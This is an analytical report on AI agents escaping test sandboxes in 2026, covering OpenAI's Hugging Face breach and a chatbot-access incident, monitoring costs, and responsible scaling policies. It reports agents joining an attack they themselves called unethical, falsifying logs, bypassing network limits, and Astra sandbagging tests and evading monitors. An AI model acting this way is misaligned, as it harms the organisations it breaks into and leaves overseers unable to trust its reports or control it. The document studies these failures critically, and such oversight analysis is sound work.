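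OpenAI also ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It had a good reason to remove the filters that block hacking requests, since a model that refuses to hack will look less capable than it is. But later experiments showed that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI could probably have kept some of this protection and still measured the model's abilities, because an instruction to stay within the assigned task needn't stop a model from attempting that task.

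The model's own training gave little protection. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board as the attack began, and more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." These refusals made little difference because hundreds of other agents took part.

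Each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes relied on the same service, so a flaw in that service opened many of them at once. The beta-factor model predicts this kind of isolation failure. OpenAI now wants independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack.

### Incidents at other developers

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that a review of about 141,000 test runs had found that its models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had an isolation practice but didn't apply it correctly, because the tests were misconfigured. The earliest case dated from April, which suggests that monitoring at the time was absent or too weak to catch it. The later review, also a basic practice, did catch the break-ins, but only after the harm was done.

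Meta and Google have disclosed test incidents too. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. These reports make it hard to blame the incidents on one careless team at OpenAI, but they don't show that the companies are equally careful, since the number of incidents found depends on how hard each company looks for them.

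OpenAI's own searches have found more incidents. On 18 June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal while looking for information on public spending on medicines, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. The agent opened some private files, though the Australian authorities said these contained no individuals' personal data. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. It therefore followed the basic practice of telling affected parties, but slowly. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

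### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first shut down the tests and locked away the model that had driven the attack. It then rebuilt its research environment, removing the shared software service from the sandboxes, putting risky code in stronger virtual machines and restricting network access at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. It also began using its own models to search for weaknesses in these barriers. During this work, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

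The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that played a smaller part in the attack. For Astra, a more capable model, it also covers all other tool use. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions in more detail. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

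These rules address a weakness that better detection couldn't have fixed, because on 27 June staff investigated an alert and decided to carry on. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop. OpenAI has also promised to specify which teams must respond and who can halt a run or approve its restart. Its board's safety committee oversees these practices.

OpenAI tested the monitoring retrospectively on activity from the July incident and found it very effective at flagging that activity. The company says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

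That is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A retrospective test also can't show how staff who are tired or busy will react to a real alert when stopping means losing a day of training.

### The 20 September incident

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but when its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

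Detection worked well in this case. According to Mediafax, the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began examining it three minutes later. But Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped at all. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, about five times the 30 minutes allowed for ruling out a false alarm in the most serious cases.

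OpenAI had used isolation, but it was again insufficient. In August, the company had described network controls designed so that a single compromised component wouldn't give an agent internet access, but in September a single gap did. OpenAI blocked this route at two independent layers only after the incident, and either layer should be enough. The company admitted that it had assumed in its safety case both that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

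The second assumption also proved unreliable, and the quick alert on 20 September was partly luck. When OpenAI looked back, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar means, and the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of them. Some reviews had treated an attempt as a failure because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had left the sandbox.

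OpenAI stopped the run, then halted other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said the halt would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more security testing. It also abandoned further training of the model involved. It noted that the training process had already been penalising this behaviour correctly, so a reward that mistakenly encouraged cheating can't explain the incident.

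### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", meaning that the monitors need about a fifth as much computing power as running the agents they monitor.

Monitoring uses much less than 20 percent of OpenAI's total compute unless nearly all of that compute goes to monitored inference. If a quarter of it did, for example, monitoring would use 5 percent of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't disclosed the share. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between types of work, so 20 percent may be a poor guide to any particular training run.

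The estimate leaves out the engineers who build the system, the staff who answer its alerts and the training time lost to false alarms. These may well cost more than the computing power. OpenAI says the wider security work since July has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but hasn't given a figure. Still, a company with the money to run tens of thousands of agents on one hacking test can evidently afford to monitor them.

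### Better execution, or always one incident behind?

The July attack is good evidence that companies fail to carry out safety measures they already know about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI had three good chances to intervene before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and it could have stopped the tests each time without inventing new safeguards. Monitors it already had would probably have given it a fourth chance.

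The right response was harder to see at the time than it is in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed in those weeks. If there were hundreds, the advice of 27 June was an understandable mistake, and stopping for every alert would have halted research. But even that many false alarms wouldn't excuse the restart on 7 July or the decision to leave the monitors off.

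The September incident is better evidence for the other view, that ordinary practice is always one incident behind. By then OpenAI had moved staff to safety work and spent weeks attacking its own defences, but an agent still found a gap that the company had missed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident proved insufficient. They dealt with known routes out of the sandbox, so an agent could still escape by a route nobody had thought of. Collman and colleagues describe this problem when they criticise companies for guarding only against dangers they can list.

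The July incident was more harmful than the September one, though. In July, agents spent days inside another company's systems before OpenAI noticed. In September, an agent asked a chatbot some questions, and staff stopped it within three hours. Faster detection probably limited the damage, even though prevention had failed in a new way. Repairing a known flaw doesn't stop an escape by an unfamiliar route, but a monitor that looks for signs of escape can still catch it. Ordinary practice therefore seems to fix the flaws that let agents out only after an incident exposes them, but it may still limit the damage from a new kind of escape.

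This advantage depends on people reacting faster than agents can do damage. In July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A response as slow as September's, which took a little under three hours, would have interrupted them well before the end. Agents working ten times as fast would have made the same progress in less than 80 minutes, before anyone stopped them. OpenAI's plan to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases is therefore sensible, but the automatic stop failed in its first serious trial.

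Chance may also explain part of the difference. The September agent was searching for answers to a quiz-like question and had no obvious use for another company's servers. Nobody can tell from one case whether a more persistent agent would have done more with the same access.

The evidence for both views comes largely from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that confirming the report's claims was outside their remit. The accounts of the missed warnings, the retrospective test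 and the September timings therefore depend on OpenAI's word. Its admission about 27 June is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but its claim that the new monitors would have caught the attack deserves more doubt because it makes the company look good.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the records it examined, about 7 percent. All the falsifications it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately use. The two statements may refer to different logs, but outsiders would need to know which logs each one covers before relying on either.

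A better comparison would use the number of escapes per thousand runs before and after August, including those the monitors missed at the time. OpenAI has begun a review of its agents' past activity, which it expects to take months and which could provide part of the answer. A falling rate would support the case for better execution, while a steady rate, with new escape routes replacing old ones, would support the view that the company is always catching up.

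Safeguards that lag one incident behind are tolerable as long as the incidents are small enough to learn from. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Two months later OpenAI had another warning shot, which was mild. But the company had no control over how serious it would be, because the agent was already outside the sandbox when the first alert came.

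## How a responsible scaling policy turns a test result into a decision

Three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI had to decide what to do with a more capable model. On 7 August 2026, it announced that Astra, which was still in development, might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its responsible scaling policy. It began releasing the model within four weeks.

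A responsible scaling policy starts with a threat model, an account of how people could use an AI model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it unprompted. The developer uses this to set a capability threshold, then tests its models against it. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Someone has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough, and someone with authority has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or halt work on it. Early mistakes affect the later steps, because if a test misses a dangerous capability, nobody will ask for the safeguards it requires.

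### The versions in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears unchanged since version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on Californian and European legal requirements, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is at version 3.1, from 17 April 2026.

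Anthropic has changed its policy's design the most. In the first version, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both a class of model and the precautions for it. From October 2024, a level meant only a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic has used the levels only for protections it already has. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't.

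| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| Levels | High, then Critical | One threshold per danger | Tracked Capability Levels for some dangers, then Critical Capability Levels |
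| Effect of crossing | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Anthropic's planned protections, plus a strong argument for safety that it recommends to every developer | Tracked: assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk. Critical: the most rigorous governance and mitigation |

METR compiled Google DeepMind's list of dangers from version 3.0, the edition before the current one.

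The same model can cross a threshold at one company and none at another. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking ability like Astra's wouldn't cross one by itself. Anthropic can still restrict such a model, but its policy doesn't tie that decision to a test result in advance.

### From a feared harm to a threshold

Developers build threat models from security research, expert advice and past incidents. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the model's relevant ability. The harm must have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't fit these criteria, while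 Google DeepMind kept harmful manipulation on its list.

A company can foresee a danger and still require safeguards in the wrong circumstances. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get past the company's sandboxes and monitors could compromise its ability to control every other risk. But for models at the High cyber level, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". The attack on Hugging Face began in a test run, which arguably isn't a deployment.

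A threshold describes a feared harm in terms of what a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. It reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only the goal.

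A threshold fails if a company can't tell when a model has reached it. Anthropic has had this problem with its threshold for automated research, which is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the second condition wouldn't be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration, but a company that waits for a change in the overall trend may recognise that start late.

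### Testing with a margin

OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each test has a score, chosen beforehand, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a closer look, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

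Collman and colleagues had criticised companies for treating a test result as the limit of a model's ability. OpenAI's April 2025 text addresses that criticism in principle by treating any single result as a lower bound. In practice, OpenAI can still stop investigating if a model scores low on the automated tests.

A weak test matters because it can underestimate what a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An attacker would certainly use these techniques, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models substantially.

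A model can also cross a threshold between two tests, so developers need a safety margin. Suppose a company tests its models each time "effective compute" quadruples. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods.) Suppose also that a pass is supposed to mean that the model would need more than six times its present effective compute, $C$, to reach the threshold. The next test comes at $4C$, so even then the model should be short of the threshold by a factor of

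$$\frac{6C}{4C} = 1.5.$$

If the true margin is only threefold, though, the model becomes dangerous at $3C$ and the company doesn't find out until $4C$.

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer like this. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to demonstrate the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't support confident predictions of that kind. It replaced the number with a requirement to make an affirmative case, supported by informal forecasts, that a model is far enough from the threshold. The new requirement better reflects the limits of the science, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

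Better tools and further fine-tuning can improve a model, as more compute can, so Anthropic also set a limit on the number of months between tests. It extended this limit from three months to six in 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late and deciding that the short interval encouraged rushed work. Google DeepMind has instead added an earlier threshold, called Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, these levels trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant, before it reaches a Critical Capability Level.

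None of this helps much if a model recognises the test and holds back. OpenAI's rule is to find a testing method that overcomes such sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. That rule works only if staff notice or suspect the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the model could underperform in evaluations without its monitors catching it. The researchers had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so this is evidence of ability, not habit. But it makes a low score from this kind of model less reassuring.

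The evidence doesn't always show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This is a sensible response to doubt, since an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missed danger.

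### Choosing safeguards and approving them

OpenAI requires staff to list the ways a model could cause the harm, match each one with safeguards, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. They should also set an "efficacy threshold", the level of performance each safeguard has to reach. They consider malicious users separately from a misaligned model, because a filter on users' requests won't stop an agent that breaks into a server on its own. The resulting Safeguards Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group with an estimate of the remaining risk.

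A safeguard that works against one attacker may fail against a stronger one. RAND, a research organisation, has defined security levels for protecting model weights against increasingly capable attackers. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind now uses "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for any developer whose models could replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons, but for its own models it promises protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard.

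The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard with no numerical threshold. If it isn't satisfied, it can ask for more tests, recommend better safeguards or propose a narrower release. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its process. These judgments can go wrong even when the test results are accurate, because people must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable when a finished model is ready for release.

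At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group and its chair, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

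So at both companies, the person responsible for commercial success normally makes the decision. This makes it clear who is accountable, but exposes the decision to the commercial pressure the policy is supposed to guard against. An advisory group can record its objections but can't stop a release.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. All its earlier models had been at the High level or below.

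The April 2025 framework's main instruction for a Critical model was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. It contained no such standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that month, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

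OpenAI therefore had to design the safeguards while the model was in development. On 7 August, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Many tasks were still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI promised to revise the framework and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current one.

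On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The evidence for this was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the announcement describes only a few, so it is unclear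 whether Astra met it. OpenAI seems to have been cautious and treated the threshold as met.

The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and here the published evidence is weaker. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but the announcement gives no efficacy threshold, so readers can't tell what score would have been too low. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with probability

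$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and the released product has further layers, including classifiers that check for misuse and stricter refusals for suspicious accounts.

To test for misaligned behaviour, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But a model that recognised the trap would also have a perfect score. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The safety overview also disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes monitoring harder. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when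 researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

The release began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow within days. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* says the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI initially limited those abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work.

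| Step | What OpenAI had specified in April 2025 | What it settled in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Misuse by attackers and harm by the model itself | How both could happen during development as well as after release |
| Threshold | The definition of Critical | Whether Astra met it |
| Evaluation | Automated tests, with expert testing if needed | The particular tests, including one built from 20 recent flaws |
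| Safeguards | None for Critical; halt until specified | Isolation, encryption, universal monitoring, alignment tests before internal use, stronger refusals |
| Sufficiency | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | That the new safeguards met this test |
| Approval | Advisory group recommends, chief executive decides, board can reverse | No new procedure announced |
| Outcome | Halt, or proceed once safeguards suffice | Partial pause, then broad release with restricted cyber features |

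Whether OpenAI followed its own policy depends partly on what "halt" meant. OpenAI could argue that it specified adequate controls on 7 August, which ended the duty to halt on the same day that duty might have begun. It could also argue that the duty didn't apply until it had made a firm determination. But the framework covers models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, and calls for "extreme caution" with them. A stricter reader would say that all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had published a standard for Critical models and shown that it met that standard.

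The promise to update the framework first is clearer, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have kept it. In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI applied the existing framework and didn't mention a new edition, and the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest. OpenAI described many of its new safeguards publicly, but it wrote the standard and judged its own compliance within the same few weeks, with a valuable model ready to sell.

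The policy still seems to have affected what happened. OpenAI disclosed the danger before release, added monitoring because of it and withheld some abilities from ordinary users. It is harder to say how much delay the policy caused, because OpenAI attributes its two-week training pause to the Hugging Face attack.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it couldn't rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, kept a rule from October 2024 that required stronger protections unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below a threshold.

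Unlike OpenAI in August 2026, Anthropic had described its safeguards in advance. Its plan, published seven months before the May 2025 decision, had four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines suspicious exchanges more closely, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways round the safeguards. The plan also listed future security measures, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access to model weights. By May 2025, Anthropic had been building the system for months, and the main decision was whether to switch it on.

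The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because ASL-3 was an easier case. Its weapons threshold resembles OpenAI's High level in biology, and OpenAI also outlined safeguards for that level in June 2025, as its models approached it. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability is higher. Anthropic left its own higher levels largely unspecified for years, then abandoned fixed lists of controls for future models.

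Anthropic also changed the ASL-3 standard shortly before applying it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the model's refusals, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That may be right, but the timing was convenient for Anthropic. Outsiders could at least compare the two versions and object to the change, whereas they had no earlier standard to compare with the safeguards OpenAI chose for Astra.

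## Vague wording in responsible scaling policies

OpenAI's policy required only that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It set no fixed standard for this, so neither outsiders nor the company could prove whether OpenAI had followed the rule. Responsible scaling policies often use wording like this, which can leave open what counts as dangerous, how good the safeguards must be, whether the company has to act at all, or how it will decide.

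### Four kinds of vagueness

Some thresholds don't specify a test. OpenAI's High threshold in biology refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices, meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Suppose 5 percent of novices could complete a laboratory procedure with the older tools and 8 percent could do it with the model. The success rate would be 60 percent higher in relative terms, but only three percentage points higher in absolute terms. OpenAI doesn't specify which comparison matters or how large the difference has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the policy doesn't describe the capability tests in detail, so readers have to look for them in the reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

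The usual defence of vague wording is that nobody knows enough to be more exact. People can agree that an ability would be dangerous long before they know how to test for it, and a precise rule written too early may rely on the wrong measurement. OpenAI's history supports this. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release only models whose risk rating was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The rule was clear, but staff were supposed to determine the rating by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI dropped this approach in 2025, calling it "flawed". A model trained to refuse will do badly on such tests even if an attacker can easily talk it out of refusing.

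A precise threshold can also be met too late. A model reaches the Critical level in AI research, by one of OpenAI's definitions, if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. At four weeks per generation, three generations' worth of improvement would arrive in twelve weeks, while OpenAI was still waiting to see whether the pace would last. OpenAI recognises that this is a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much harder to measure.

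Other clauses describe safeguards only by the result they should achieve. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents High and Critical as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments", but the main commitment is to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An appendix suggests ways to check this, such as timing how quickly staff fix a newly discovered way around refusals, but it sets no time limit, and OpenAI calls the list illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't state any level of assurance.

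OpenAI could specify the result its safeguards must achieve without specifying the safeguards themselves. For example, it could promise that expert testers with a stated budget would get past its safeguards in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, and let its engineers use whatever worked. There is a good reason to leave the method open, since a company that had promised to use a particular filter would have to maintain it even after attackers had learned to evade it. OpenAI is already more specific about computer security, where standards are older. For High models, it requires multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock and regular audits by outsiders.

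A policy can also word a duty as an option. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on legal requirements, includes the sentence "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI complies with this whether or not it consults anyone. Some caution is practical because few organisations can run a laboratory study of weapons risk, and they may be busy when a model is ready. But a company could promise to use outside testers unless none were available, and to publish the reason if it went ahead without them.

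It isn't always clear whether "may" means that a step is optional. In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether protections are adequate "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group". Under the Preparedness Framework, that group must assess every covered release. The new wording could be loose drafting, since OpenAI promises in the same account to do a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. It could also mean that the group now reviews fewer decisions.

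Finally, a policy can leave the decision to the company's judgment. Under both of OpenAI's frameworks, whether a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgment is unavoidable. A model may score well because it saw the answers in training, or badly because the test software broke, and staff would make worse decisions if a rule forced them to ignore this. Judgment can also make a company more cautious, as when OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out. But the same wording would allow OpenAI to explain away a worrying score. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major releases, which would help outsiders spot this, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise.

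### OpenAI's two frameworks compared

OpenAI's two frameworks cover much the same dangers. The Frontier Governance Framework is the document OpenAI offers as its compliance with California's law on frontier AI and, in summary form, with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In some ways it is the broader of the two. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's, and it also covers harmful manipulation. But it asks less of OpenAI on outside testing, internal use and stopping development:

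| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models | If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may" ask for outside help |
| Internal use | Covers important agents used only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal use "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets round oversight |
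| Stopping development | "Halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while risk is above an acceptable level; no rule on halting development |

The two documents differ less on outside testing than they appear to. The Preparedness Framework requires it only after OpenAI has decided that a release needs deeper testing and that testing is feasible. A company that wanted to avoid outside testers could do so under either document.

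The gap on internal use is more serious. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and to some internal uses, but OpenAI doesn't specify which internal uses. The framework might not cover a prototype that staff are only testing, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. It also might not cover an employee's misuse of an internal model, unless the misuse involved the model evading oversight.

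OpenAI writes in the newer document that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This suggests that OpenAI wouldn't approve a model with unacceptable risk, but it never commits to that.

California's law may explain some of the softer wording. The state can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the firmest promises in another document. OpenAI's promise to halt is in its Preparedness Framework, which isn't the document it has designated for the law, so the state arguably can't enforce that promise. The separation also has a less cynical explanation, since OpenAI describes the newer framework, which it did designate, as meeting baseline legal requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

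The Frontier Governance Framework has firmer commitments on procedure. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI met that deadline much more easily than they can judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Preparedness Framework has no such deadline, and the announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November showed no sign of the revision promised in August 2026.

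### SaferAI's scores for twelve policies

Quoting weak clauses can make any policy look bad. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, assessed the policies more systematically. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve companies that had published policies after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions.

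A policy scored 0 percent on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 10 percent for a bare acknowledgement, 25 percent for limited information, 50 percent for a moderate account with important gaps, and 75 percent or more for substantial detail. A promise that the company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may". One researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a company can point to the exact judgment it disputes.

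Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The last column below shows what a company would score if it adopted the highest-scoring provision among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
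|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The companies did worst at identifying new categories of risk. None committed to a process for doing so, and every score was 10 percent or lower. They did little better at defining how much risk they would accept. xAI said it wanted to prevent certain attacks from causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none of the twelve companies gave a maximum acceptable probability of harm. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

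Promises to halt development when safeguards fall short were also weak. The highest score for such a policy was only 50 percent, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each received. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which makes the shutdown optional and leaves both adjectives undefined.

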